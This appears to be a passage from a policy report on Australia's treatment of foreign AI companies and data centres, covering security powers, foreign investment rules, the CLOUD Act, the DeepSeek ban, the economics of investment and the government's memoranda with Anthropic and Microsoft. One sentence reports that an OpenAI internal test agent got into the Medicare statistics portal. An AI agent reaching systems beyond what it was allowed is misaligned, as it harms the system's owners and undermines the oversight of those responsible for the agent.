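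The same paper proposed a power to impose lasting conditions on a company. These could include a minimum number of security-cleared Australian directors, separation of sensitive data from the parent company's systems, or a ban on anyone overseas, such as an engineer in Seattle, administering critical systems. The minister would review each set of conditions within a year and then at least every two years.

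The government would not publish the directions, so companies have reason to worry about how they would learn the rules. Secrecy makes sense for an individual vulnerability, but it would also make it hard for anyone outside government to tell whether ministers treated an American cloud company as strictly as a Chinese one.

### When a foreigner buys the data centre

The Treasurer's power over foreign investment applies earlier, when a foreign company buys or builds. For a data centre, the Treasurer can set conditions on things like where data is kept, who can access it and who sits on the board. Foreign investors need approval to buy into a "national security business" whatever the price, and the investment rules define that term partly by reference to the SOCI Act. If the SOCI Act expands to cover more data centres, more of their foreign buyers will need the Treasurer's approval, unless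 the government changes the investment rules.

In our example, the conditions would bind whoever invested in the Sydney site, but they might not bind an American AI company that only rented computing time there.

The main weakness is that the Treasurer generally sets conditions when approving a transaction, but foreign law can change afterwards, or a company can appoint new directors. Home Affairs pointed this out when arguing for its own power to set conditions. Since 2021, a last-resort power has let the Treasurer reopen some approvals on national security grounds, but only in limited circumstances.

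In 2016 a Chinese consortium bought almost half of the British parent of Global Switch, whose Sydney data centre held Defence files. The data centre was still in Australia and subject to Australian law, but Defence announced the next year that it would remove its sensitive files. The move took far longer than planned.

In May 2026 the government promised to decide all low-risk foreign investment applications within 30 days from January 2027, remove ineffective conditions and make a narrow extension to screening for the most sensitive businesses, according to the lobbying firm Hawker Britton's *Further Reform to the Foreign Investment Framework* (2026). The Treasurer would also be able to set more flexible conditions, which might require an investor to act before the purchase as well as after it, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). In August the Treasury began consulting on existing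 conditions, as Talwani reported in *Treasury consults on foreign investment framework reforms* (2026).

### The CLOUD Act

None of these rules stops an American judge from signing a warrant. In 2013 American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored overseas. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the matter by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. A provider of communications or computing services must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it keeps the data.

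The US CLOUD Act does not let American police browse foreign servers. To get the contents of someone's files, prosecutors normally need a warrant, and a judge must find probable cause that the files hold evidence of a crime. The Act covers any provider within the reach of American courts, so an Australian cloud company with a substantial American business could also receive a warrant. A company that runs AI models for customers probably counts as a provider.

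Australia and the United States signed an agreement under the US CLOUD Act in December 2021, and it took effect in January 2024. It mainly helps police. Australian investigators who wanted messages from an American platform used to send a request through both governments, which could take many months. They can now send an order directly to the company, and American law no longer prevents the company from answering. American investigators can do the same with Australian providers. Orders must concern offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison, and neither country may use them to target the other's government bodies or people in the other's territory.

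Those limits protect Australian health records only against orders under the agreement. Each government keeps its other legal powers, and American prosecutors could already serve a domestic warrant on an American company. The agreement also does not change the laws under which American intelligence agencies collect communications.

The company could challenge the warrant. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel or narrow an order if the customer is not American and complying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The Privacy Act's exception for foreign law could weaken this challenge, because if the Act excuses the disclosure, the company has less of a conflict to show the judge. The company would have a stronger argument for My Health Record data, which cannot legally be taken overseas.

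US prosecutors are unlikely to demand a batch of Australian patient summaries from a cloud provider. Few American criminal cases depend on an Australian's medical history, and under US Justice Department policy, prosecutors should normally seek data from an organisation itself before going to its provider. But a court can order the provider to keep a warrant secret, so the agency whose data was sought might not learn of it.

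The usual technical defence is encryption with keys that only the customer holds. The company can then hand over only encrypted data, and the CLOUD Act does not oblige it to decrypt that data. This protects stored data well but is poorly suited to AI, because a model has to process a readable record to summarise it. Some newer chips reduce the exposure by keeping data encrypted outside the processor during this work, but the customer must then trust the chip and the software around it. A simpler precaution is for the company to keep no prompts or answers after delivery, so that it has little to hand over under a warrant.

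The SOCI conditions that Home Affairs proposed might protect data more than any promise in a contract, because an American parent that cannot get into its Australian subsidiary's systems has a better claim that it does not control the data. An American court might not accept this claim, since a parent can usually give its subsidiary orders.

### The top-secret cloud

In July 2024 the government announced that the American company Amazon Web Services (AWS) would build a cloud to hold TOP SECRET data for Australia's intelligence agencies and Defence, at a cost of about A$2 billion over ten years. AWS was to build three data centres at secret locations in Australia, through an Australian subsidiary and with security-cleared staff. The government expected the system to be running by 2027.

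The agencies wanted to search and share large collections of intelligence faster, including with the United States. The US Central Intelligence Agency had hired AWS to build a similar cloud in 2013, and using a cloud that works like the Americans' makes sharing easier. No Australian company had built one at that scale.

The government has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot check its terms on equipment ownership, software updates or disputes. Isolation from the public internet and cleared local staff would make it hard for Amazon's headquarters to hand anything over. The agencies would therefore be in a far stronger position than our health agency, but they would still depend on Amazon to maintain the software.

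### DeepSeek and the treatment of Chinese suppliers

The government took a very different approach to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became one of the most popular apps in the world in January 2025. On 4 February, Stephanie Foster, the secretary of Home Affairs, issued a binding direction under the PSPF. It required federal agencies to prevent the use or installation of DeepSeek products, apps and web services and to remove any they found, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reported that Foster had found an "unacceptable level of security risk". Most states and territories followed.

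A South Australian Government ruling required agencies to manage the risk of exposing data to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law". The word "extrajudicial" separates Chinese law, which obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work and gives them no independent court in which to resist, from the US CLOUD Act, under which a judge issues warrants.

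The government used the same power against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, on government devices in April 2023, and against the Russian security company Kaspersky in February 2025. In February 2026 it directed agencies to update networking systems made by the American company Cisco and check them for break-ins. The different treatment is reasonable because updates could fix the flaw in Cisco's systems. Since October 2025 agencies have also had to remove anything on a central deny list, with exemptions for "legitimate business reasons", according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025).

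The government described its approach to DeepSeek as "country-agnostic", according to a NewsWire story reposted as *Australia's Significant Move Against Chinese AI App*. The rules name no country, but in practice the results largely follow Australia's alliances.

There is a good case for treating American companies differently from DeepSeek. The United States is an ally that already shares much of its intelligence with Australia, while the Australian Signals Directorate has publicly blamed Chinese state hackers for breaking into Australian networks. American companies sign contracts with the government, submit to certification and can challenge their own government in court, as Microsoft did. DeepSeek offered a consumer app and stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China.

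However, the test of extrajudicial direction is a poor guide to what the US government might do. The executive branch issued the June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models without a judge first approving it. The order cut off a service but exposed nobody's data, so a review of data risks would not have predicted it. Home Affairs' definition of foreign influence covers companies that a government can compel to act against Australian interests, which closely fits that order.

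The DeepSeek direction also covers products that may not carry the risk it cites, such as DeepSeek's published weights running on a disconnected Australian server. Hidden behaviour or political slant in the model could still justify a ban, but those are different reasons and need different tests.

Home Affairs wants to extend this kind of ban beyond government. Under its proposed SOCI powers, the minister could order every operator in a sector to stop using a high-risk supplier's product by a set date. The minister would first have to consider the cost and time needed to replace the product and, where practicable, consult affected companies. Banks, power companies and private hospitals, which the DeepSeek direction does not bind, could then face the same rule as federal agencies.

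Other friendly countries may have the stronger complaint about even-handedness. An agency must assess Mistral's foreign ownership before buying directly from the French company, unless Mistral obtains a hosting certificate. For OFFICIAL information, the agency can buy from OpenAI without that assessment. Home Affairs has given its own assurance for OpenAI and Anthropic, which saves each agency from repeating the work, and it could do the same for Mistral or an Australian developer. Until it does, agencies can most easily choose the American AI companies they already use.

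## What foreign AI investment is worth to Australia

The American companies whose models federal agencies already use also promise to build in Australia. An investment is "announced" when a company says publicly that it intends to spend the money, "committed" once the company has signed something costly to break, such as a long lease or an order for chips, and "spent" once the company has paid builders and suppliers. The Australian Bureau of Statistics surveys businesses about their spending every quarter, but nobody audits the press releases that announce investments.

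National benefit is what Australians gain from an investment, minus the money that leaves the country, the public's costs and what the same workers and land would have earned anyway. A very large investment in a data centre can therefore bring a fairly small national benefit.

### What companies have announced

The government's best-known figure is the National AI Plan's "more than $100 billion". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote only that between 2023 and 2025 companies announced plans for data centre investments that could grow to that amount. The plan cited Project Southgate and multibillion-dollar investments by Microsoft and Amazon, according to CRN's *New National AI Plan wants to build a “world-class AI ecosystem”*.

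| Project | Amount | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft data centres | A$5 billion over two years | October 2023 | The two years ended in late 2025 |
| Amazon data centres | A$20 billion, 2025 to 2029 | June 2025 | Part-way through |
| Project Southgate (Firmus, CDC and Nvidia) | Up to A$73.3 billion by 2028 | Late 2025 | Firmus and CDC have split, and Firmus's share float failed |
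| NextDC's S7 site in Sydney, with OpenAI | A$7 billion | December 2025 | Memorandum of understanding; NextDC has paused new projects |

Southgate is a plan by Firmus, an Australian AI infrastructure company, to fill data centres with chips from the American company Nvidia. If the A$100 billion includes Southgate at its full size of 1.6 gigawatts, that project accounts for A$73.3 billion of it. Williams (2025), in *Australia targets up to AUD $73.3 billion boost for AI by 2028*, reported the same amount as a national figure, the private data centre investment anticipated under the government's plan.

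Amazon had already announced A$13.2 billion for 2023 to 2027, so anyone who adds its two programmes together probably counts some money twice.

NextDC, Australia's largest independent data centre operator, signed a memorandum with OpenAI for the S7 project, which was to be privately funded. The trade publication Climate Control News wrongly described the project as a A$7 billion federal boost and reported that the government had signed the memorandum with NextDC. The money may not even be foreign, since under the usual model NextDC would borrow to build the site and OpenAI would be its tenant.

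Foreign investment figures can also include purchases of existing businesses. In 2024 a group led by the American investment firm Blackstone agreed to buy AirTrunk, a Sydney data centre operator, for about A$24 billion. A sale like that adds no data centre capacity to the country, though the new owner may build more.

Figures for past years are smaller but more certain. The plan cites an estimate by the property consultancy Knight Frank that Australia attracted A$10 billion of data centre investment in 2024, second only to the United States. Private investors put A$700 million into AI firms in Australia that year, about 7% of that amount.

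Goldman Sachs has a lower figure than the government for the whole building boom. It put data centre spending in Australia and New Zealand at A$50 billion to A$65 billion over the current cycle, according to Zhang's article *居民抗议卡住供电，“澳洲版CoreWeave”暴跌45%！AI基建交付担忧蔓延* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The bank expected demand in the two countries to reach 5.2 gigawatts by 2030. At Southgate's price per megawatt, A$65 billion would buy only about 1.4 gigawatts, so Goldman's figure probably leaves out most of the chips, which data centres' customers often buy themselves. The A$100 billion figure appears to mix projects that include chips with projects that do not.

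### Two setbacks in October 2026

On 7 October 2026 Firmus expected to list on the Australian share market later that month at a value of about A$44 billion, according to The Queenslander's *Tech companies fight to convince Aussies of benefits* (2026). It had just confirmed its split with CDC over how to expand the country's capacity. Within days the float had failed because investors baulked at the valuation, Weisenberger (2026) reported in *AI data centre frenzy*.

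NextDC's trouble began in Maribyrnong, Melbourne, where the electricity network company Jemena was putting up high-voltage poles to supply NextDC's M3 data centre. In September, according to Zhang, residents blocked Jemena's vehicles with their own cars and filled in the trenches. Jemena stopped work and did not expect to resume before February 2027. On 21 October NextDC cut its forecast of operating earnings for the year by about a third and paused all new projects and land purchases. Its shares fell 42% (Ganglani 2026, *Community opposition just cost Australia's NextDC 42% of its market value*).

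NextDC's capital spending in the financial year to June 2026 was A$3.4 billion, against revenue of A$496.5 million, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *墨尔本项目延期，NextDC下调本财年EBITDA预期，盘中跌超44%* (2026). After the Melbourne delay, it cut its planned spending for the following year from at least A$5.25 billion to between A$4.5 billion and A$5 billion. Its chief executive, Craig Scroggie, told investors that it would stop work on any site without an existing customer commitment. Unless OpenAI has turned its memorandum into a contract, that seems to rule out work on S7 for now.

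NextDC's trouble came from a stalled grid connection, not from the worldwide fall in AI shares in October and November 2026. But the fall makes recovery harder, because investors now want higher returns before they lend to companies like NextDC. Goldman Sachs had warned eight days before the fall that the company might be short of more than A$1 billion. Neither setback involved an American AI company pulling out of Australia, but American companies may find fewer local partners able to build for them.

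### A 100-megawatt example

What would Australia keep from a data centre that did go ahead, such as a 100-megawatt one owned by an American AI company and used for training?

NextDC planned S7 for 550 megawatts at A$7 billion, or about A$13 million per megawatt, which is the price of a building with power and cooling. Southgate's A$73.3 billion for 1.6 gigawatts is about A$46 million per megawatt, which must include the chips. The difference, A$33 million per megawatt, is roughly the cost of the computing equipment. At about 50,000 to 65,000 chips per 100 megawatts, that is a believable A$50,000 to A$66,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and networking.

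Almost all the computing equipment comes from overseas, and the building also contains imported generators, chillers and switchgear. The table assumes that these building parts account for 40% of the building budget.

| | Total cost | Spent in Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | A$1.3 billion | A$0.8 billion |
| Chips, servers and networking | A$3.3 billion | Almost nothing |
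| Total | A$4.6 billion | A$0.8 billion |

A headline investment of A$4.6 billion leads to about A$0.8 billion of local spending, or 17%. In the national accounts, investment rises by A$4.6 billion but imports rise by A$3.8 billion, so only the difference adds to gross domestic product (GDP).

Most of the jobs are in construction. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the first site of OpenAI's Stargate programme, in Abilene, Texas, had about 1,500 construction workers and was expected to keep about 100 permanent staff. A 100-megawatt site might need a thousand builders for two years and 50 to 100 people afterwards. Builders' wages are a gain to Australia only to the extent that they exceed what the builders would have earned elsewhere. Australia is short of construction workers, so many of them would otherwise have been building houses.

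Once running, the site would buy about 876 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost about A$88 million at A$100 per megawatt-hour. Wages and maintenance might bring annual local spending to A$120 million. Most of that spending is on electricity, which costs money to generate, so only the suppliers' profit on it is a gain.

Tax could be the largest lasting benefit, but the amount depends on how the company arranges its accounts. A training centre has no customers, so the American parent would normally pay its Australian subsidiary the site's costs plus a small margin, and own the finished model itself. The site costs about A$850 million a year, including running costs and the cost of the chips spread over five years and the building over twenty. With a margin of 8%, the subsidiary would make a profit of A$68 million and pay about A$20 million in company tax. The model might earn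 billions, but the parent would report that income outside Australia.

A tax concession could cancel even that. Since 2021, Australia's research and development tax incentive has been worth up to 16.5 cents more than an ordinary deduction for each dollar a large company spends on research, on up to A$150 million of spending a year. The maximum benefit is almost A$25 million a year. To qualify, a training run would have to be genuinely experimental, which is a legal question, but frontier developers could make a decent case.

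The last step is to subtract public costs. A data centre operator pays for its own connection to the grid. But upgrades to the main grid serve many users and are hard to charge to one project, as the law firm Mallesons pointed out in *AI data centres in Australia*. If other customers paid A$100 million towards such an upgrade, this would offset about five years of the tax.

This does not make the data centre a bad deal for Australia, which would gain some tax, skilled work and business for local suppliers while spending little of its own money. But the gain is probably tens of millions of dollars a year, on a project that ministers would announce as worth A$4.6 billion. An ordinary cloud data centre would do better in some of these ways, because it has Australian customers and holds fewer expensive chips.

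### The Productivity Commission's growth estimate

The larger economic gain would come from Australian workplaces using AI. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over the next decade.

The commission drew on studies that break jobs down into tasks and estimate what share of them AI could speed up, how often firms would find it worth the money and how much they would save each time. From these it judged that AI would probably raise multifactor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by more than 2.3% over ten years. It converted this into a gain of about 4.3% in output per hour worked. The second figure is larger because more productive firms invest more, which gives each worker more capital to work with. In a standard growth model, the gain in output per hour is the 2.3% divided by labour's share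 of national income, which is a little over half.

A gain of 4.3% on an economy of about A$2.7 trillion is A$116 billion, which suggests that the A$116 billion is the extra output each year by the end of the decade. As a total for all ten years, it would be a much smaller claim.

The government used to expect far more. On its web page for an earlier version of the plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected AI and automation together to contribute up to A$600 billion a year to GDP by 2030, more than a fifth of the economy. The commission's estimate is easier to believe, but it may be too low because it relied on evidence about models that companies have since replaced with much better ones. Even with better models, firms still need years to reorganise their work around any new tool.

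The gain depends very little on where the computers are. A Brisbane accountant who uses an American model saves the same time whether it runs in Sydney or Oregon. According to the National AI Plan, Australia ranked third in the world in use of Anthropic's Claude after adjusting for population, and it reached that rank before Anthropic backed a data centre in Queensland. So the A$116 billion is a reason to keep access to good models and teach people to use them, but not to accept a particular data centre unless hosting it makes access more secure or cheaper.

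### Whether training brings more than an ordinary data centre

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wrote in its September 2026 consultation paper that "AI training investment offers a step-change in benefits". It also wrote that Australia "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment" and could become the infrastructure partner for its region. Supporters of AI training expect it to bring research, skilled jobs, local access to computing and the return of Australians working overseas. The strength of the evidence for these benefits varies a good deal.

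The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future* argues that when big AI companies build and do frontier research in a country, engineers move there, institutions form partnerships and some people leave to found startups. This is plausible, but it depends on the companies doing research in the country. The evidence suggests that talent follows laboratories, and researchers can start and monitor a training run from anywhere. OpenAI's researchers have mostly stayed in San Francisco while the machines run in Texas. Google DeepMind's gathered in London because its founders were there, not because London had the computers.

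Australians working in Californian AI companies would also need a laboratory to come home to. OpenAI announced its Sydney office in August 2025, months before its memorandum with NextDC, so the office did not depend on a data centre. A company that opened a research team in Melbourne and trained its models in Texas would bring more Australians home than one that did the reverse. The government could ask for a research team as a condition of approval and count the jobs afterwards, which it could not do with a promised "ecosystem".

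Access to computing is the most promising of the four, because a contract can specify it. The Expectations already give priority to projects that offer computing to Australian innovators on favourable terms. In November 2026 the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence supported frontier training in Australia and recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use (Telecompaper, *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). The recommendation was one of more than 40 in the committee's final report (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*).

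Even two per cent of a 100-megawatt site would give researchers 1,000 to 1,300 chips. Gadi, the national research supercomputer in Canberra, was originally designed with 640 graphics processors of an older and much slower generation. But a company in the middle of a training run wants all its chips at once, so an agreement would have to specify when researchers can use theirs and whether they get new chips when the company does. Otherwise, universities may be left with old chips and the hours the company doesn't want.

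Officials and the United States Studies Centre also expect hosting the training of American AI models to give Australia influence and more reliable access to models. The figures above don't include this benefit. It might be worth far more than A$20 million in tax if it let hospitals and intelligence agencies keep using the models during a crisis, or nothing if the US government ignored Australia.

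AI training therefore brings a step-change only if companies agree to terms that ensure it. The department seems to accept this, since it follows its claim by proposing conditions on training, including investment in local skills, research and innovation. Without conditions, a remote training site could do less for Australian businesses than an ordinary cloud data centre, because Australians would rent most of the cloud centre's computers and none of the training site's.

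### Who gains and who pays

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, argues that data centres can "do much more than create construction jobs or attract investment". He said in a speech that they would underwrite new power generation and transmission, and create demand for Australian engineering and software. Whether they underwrite new power depends on energy rules that the government has yet to settle.

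Some of the government's critics doubt that the gains will reach ordinary people. The Australia Institute, a left-leaning think tank, introduced its podcast episode *Will the data centre "boom" make us better off?* (Blackman, 2026) by observing that profits were surging while living standards were not. The episode's page links to an article by the institute's chief economist, Greg Jericho, whose headline predicts "lots of noisy, energy-hungry datacentres and not much else". The worked example supports him on data centres but not on AI as a whole, because the productivity gains do not come from the data centres.

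Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to Inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) objects to how the expected benefits and costs are distributed, and to growth funded by capital rather than profit. When the National AI Plan came out, Goldenfein and fellow legal scholars argued in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* that the plan's primary goal was to make Australia attractive for international data centre investment, which would explain why the government avoided big changes to the law.

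Unions worry more about AI in workplaces than about data centres. In August 2025 the Australian Council of Trade Unions called for employers to reach agreements with their staff, including guarantees on job security and training, before bringing in AI. This concern matters for the Productivity Commission's estimate because firms save money on a task largely by spending less labour on it. The staff might then get higher pay, work shorter hours or lose their jobs, and GDP would look much the same in each case. The National AI Plan says that workers "must share fairly" in the gains, but leaves that mainly to consultation.

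Australian data centre companies argue for local ownership. Macquarie Technology told the parliamentary inquiry that the country would benefit from the boom only if it invested in locally owned centres, according to The Queenslander. ResetData, an AI infrastructure firm, wanted enough infrastructure and skills under Australian control to run strategically important work, and warned that nobody could create them quickly in an emergency. Both firms compete with the American companies, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. They are partly right about the financial benefit, because a local owner's profits stay in Australia.

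Foreign owners of data centres in Australia will bear some of the losses if the world turns out to have built too many. NextDC's shareholders lost 42% of their investment in a day, and UBS, a Swiss bank, does not expect the company to make a profit until the 2031 financial year at the earliest. If Australia is unsure whether the boom will last, it has good reason to let foreigners take part of the risk and to collect its share through tax and conditions on investment.

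People who live near a data centre also have to put up with noise, building work and new power lines. Residents of Lane Cove, in Sydney, successfully opposed one planned 150 metres from a school. Opposition like the one in Maribyrnong is predictable, because the benefits of a data centre are spread across the country while the nuisance is concentrated in a few streets, and it has now proved expensive for investors.

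Some critics want the government to approve fewer projects. Independent Australia's *Australia needs AI skills* argues that approvals should reflect demonstrable demand, the energy available and how fast the technology is changing. ATSE, the academy of technological sciences and engineering, asked for a careful assessment of benefits and costs. The government has published a headline figure of A$100 billion but no such assessment of what would remain in Australia.

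### What investors want changed

Industry representatives told the inquiry in October that the public misunderstands their work. The Queenslander's *‘Narrow’ view of AI costing Australians, inquiry told* (2026) reported their complaint that discussion of commercial AI had crowded out everything else data centres do, including running banking, communications and government services. They have a point about ordinary data centres, but the argument is weaker for a site that would only train models.

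Investors mostly complain about delay. Mallesons, which wants the government to make investment easier, names five barriers: power, water, planning, foreign investment approval and copyright. Power is the main one, because Mallesons argues that Australia can generate enough electricity but the grid cannot always deliver it where developers want it. Developers also request grid connections for projects they may never build. This "phantom demand" lengthens the queue for real projects and makes it hard for network companies to plan. The firm suggests that governments pick areas such as Western Sydney, build extra grid capacity there and charge developers for it.

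Planning approval is less of an obstacle than it was. A New South Wales authority approved 15 data centre projects in March 2026, and Victoria approved a A$1 billion project in 75 days. Mallesons argues, however, that investors value predictability as much as speed, and the Melbourne protests support this. NextDC had customers under contract and was already billing for some of the affected capacity, but could not get the power lines built.

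A foreign investor who gets approval to start a data centre as a national security business generally has 12 months to begin operating, which the Treasurer can extend to 24. Large data centres take several years to build, so investors have to apply again or ask for changes. Mallesons welcomed Treasury's offer to consider longer periods. Longer approvals seem an easy concession, since they could keep the same security conditions.

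Copyright is a harder problem, because companies that train models in Australia risk claims from the owners of the material they use, and a licensing scheme could take years to agree on. Mallesons warns that developers will go to places such as Singapore in the meantime, and may train on Australian material there. In that case Australia would lose the data centre, and its writers and musicians would go unpaid.

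## What Australia has agreed with foreign AI companies

Much of what Australia hopes to get from foreign AI companies, such as computing time for researchers or early warning of a dangerous model, depends on what the companies have signed. Since releasing the National AI Plan, the federal government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and Microsoft. It also buys software from American companies under ordinary contracts and attaches conditions to some of their investments.

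### Memorandum, contract and approval

If an AI company promises to train 1,000 Australian nurses to use its software and then trains none, the government's options depend on where the company made the promise.

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intent. Courts enforce an agreement only if the parties meant it to be legally binding, and these documents normally state that they did not. In that case, if a company broke its commitments, the government could complain publicly or privately but could not sue.

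Under a procurement contract that included the training, the government could withhold payment, claim damages or end the contract if the company didn't provide it. But a procurement contract normally covers only the goods and services that the government is paying for. Federal agencies must publish the supplier, value and dates of contracts worth A$10,000 or more, but usually not the terms.

If a company breaks the conditions of a government approval, it loses the approval or faces penalties. A foreign investor that ignores the Treasurer's conditions risks fines, prosecution and, in the worst case, an order to sell what it bought. The government can set conditions without buying anything from the company, but only when the company needs its permission. It keeps most foreign investment conditions secret.

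None of the three would obviously have helped in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal. The agent was an internal test model, so a contract to supply ChatGPT would not normally have covered it. OpenAI was presumably running it overseas, where conditions on Australian sites would not apply. OpenAI would have had a duty to tell the government only if an agreement had required it to report any incident that affected Australian systems.

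### The main agreements

Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on 1 April 2026. Its full text is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026). Three weeks later Ayres signed a longer memorandum with Jane Livesey, who runs Microsoft in Australia and New Zealand. It is in the department's *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026).

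| Agreement | Signed by | The company's side | The government's side | Dates, penalties, exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic memorandum | Ayres and Amodei, 1 April 2026 | Exchanges with the AI Safety Institute, data on AI use, support for skills and start-ups, following the Expectations | To collaborate and explore | None |
| Microsoft memorandum | Ayres and Livesey, 23 April 2026 | More data centres, safety research with the institute, cyber security work with ASD, training, following the Expectations | To collaborate and explore | None, apart from a reference to Microsoft's 2030 carbon goal |
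| Microsoft Volume Sourcing Arrangement | Digital Transformation Agency and a Microsoft affiliate | Software and services for federal agencies | Payment | Those of a commercial contract |
| OpenAI and NextDC memorandum | The two companies, December 2025 | OpenAI intends to be an early customer of the S7 site in Sydney | Not a party | None announced |

In the announcement *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft*, Ayres and Charlton welcomed an A$25 billion investment by Microsoft and a plan to train three million workers. The signed agreement contains neither figure. It refers to the A$5 billion that Microsoft announced in 2023 and states that the company intends to keep investing.

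Anthropic's announcement was also more definite than the memorandum it signed. Anthropic (2026) promised to share its findings on the risks of new models and to take part in joint safety evaluations. The memorandum refers instead to "technical exchanges and collaborations", which could mean joint testing or just occasional calls. The company also announced A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions, which would use Claude to improve disease diagnosis and computer science teaching.

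Microsoft's memorandum is more specific about research. The company intends to study with the AI Safety Institute how people come to rely on companion chatbots, including emotionally, and what would protect young users. Microsoft also commits to meeting the Expectations for data centres, but says its global approach is already consistent with them, so it may not have to change anything.

The federal government does not appear to have published a similar memorandum with OpenAI, Google or Amazon, but OpenAI has one with South Australia. Godde reported in *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer* that the premier signed it with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, at the company's San Francisco headquarters.

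### Buying AI for public servants

Government purchasing gets less attention than the memoranda, but it creates real obligations. The Digital Transformation Agency negotiates technology deals for the whole federal government. Its Volume Sourcing Arrangement with Microsoft sets the terms on which agencies buy the company's products. Amazon Web Services has had a government-wide agreement since 2019.

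In the first half of 2024 the agency ran a trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, with about 7,600 public servants. Most of those surveyed said it helped them work faster, particularly on summaries and first drafts. An assistant that comes with software the staff already use is easy for an agency to adopt, and for the same reason a rival would struggle to replace it. The government is a big customer, but its bargaining power falls as more of its work depends on one supplier.

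In its memorandum, Microsoft agrees to support the use of AI across the public service through the governance framework of the Volume Sourcing Arrangement. This is the only part of either memorandum that leads to an enforceable contract. The government could use such contracts to obtain broader commitments from AI companies. For example, it could require a supplier to report security incidents within a set number of hours, even those unrelated to the product it was selling.

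### The Anthropic memorandum, clause by clause

The Anthropic text is about a page and a half long. The table leaves out two opening paragraphs that contain only shared hopes.

| Clause | What Anthropic or the two sides would do | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Uphold Australia's laws and values | The laws apply anyway; nobody can audit the values |
| 2.1 | Technical exchanges with the AI Safety Institute and similar bodies | The institute could report how many took place and what it learned |
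| 2.2 | Explore a larger presence in Australia and work with universities | Easily, but exploring is enough to keep the promise |
| 3.1 | Use Anthropic's Economic Index, its analysis of how people use Claude, to study mining, farming, health care and finance | By whether Australian results for those industries appear |
| 3.2 | Recognise the need for more energy and welcome talks on planning it | Nothing to check |
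| 3.3 | Align its Australian operations with the Expectations | By comparing a project with the published text |
| 4.1 | Forecast infrastructure needs for frontier AI in the region | By whether a forecast appears |
| 5.1 | Support start-ups, research and training | By counting programmes, though there is no target |
| 5.2 | Take steps to give local industry and researchers access to its infrastructure; support workers' skills | By whether researchers get computing time |
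| 5.3 | Explore ways to help the public service use AI | Exploring is enough here too |

Several clauses have no subject, so it is unclear who will act. Clause 5.1, for example, begins "Powering the next generation of startups to compete globally". If no forecast of infrastructure needs appeared under clause 4.1, each side could reasonably think the other was supposed to write it.

Clause 2.2 was partly out of date when Amodei signed it. Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier that it would open a Sydney office.

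Clause 3.3 is the firmest promise, since the Expectations are public and Anthropic "will align" its operations with them. But neither the clause nor the Expectations are binding. The clause also may not cover the sites that matter most. According to the ministers' brief for the signing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), Anthropic was building its own data centres only in the United States and bought space in other companies' buildings elsewhere. If another firm builds and runs an Australian site for Anthropic, Anthropic could argue that the building's power and water use are not part of "its Australian operations".

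Clause 3.2 mostly helps Anthropic, though it reads like a concession. A company that needs a lot of electricity would want to discuss with the government where new power lines should go.

Breaking any of these promises would have no legal consequence. The memorandum has no dates, targets or penalties, and it needs no exit terms because either side can stop at will. It also gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. This protects Anthropic's competitors, but means the company gets no formal reward for keeping its promises. Ministers could still take a broken promise into account the next time the company asked for something.

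The brief described the memorandum as a kind of "head agreement", under which departments might negotiate detailed arrangements on matters such as safety or public servants' use of AI. On that view, the memorandum should be judged by what follows it. For example, ASD uses Anthropic's Mythos model, though the memorandum does not mention it.

### Meetings, a dinner and an advance copy

The government began talking to Anthropic and OpenAI well before it had a national AI plan. Documents that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law show OpenAI's side of the talks in unusual detail, although officials blacked out many pages as confidential or commercially valuable.

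In May 2025 a government affairs consultant working for OpenAI wrote to Ayres, the new industry minister, asking him to meet Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, to discuss OpenAI for Countries. Under this programme, OpenAI would help a government build data centres and give its citizens a customised ChatGPT, and the country would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Ayres's department supported looking further into joining.

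Ayres then agreed to see Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, at 8 am on 30 June. OpenAI also invited him to a private dinner with Chatterji the next evening, held jointly with the McKell Institute, a think tank close to the Labor Party. OpenAI planned to launch an "economic blueprint" for Australia that week, with ten proposals including tax incentives for businesses that adopt AI, looser procurement rules to allow more pilots, and secure access to government data for projects in the public interest. Capital Brief described the visit as "a quite forthright lobbying campaign".

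Officials advised Ayres to congratulate OpenAI on the blueprint and suggested he ask for its views on a plan for AI in the public service that the government had not yet announced. OpenAI hoped to sell to the public service, so the chance to comment on the plan was valuable to it.

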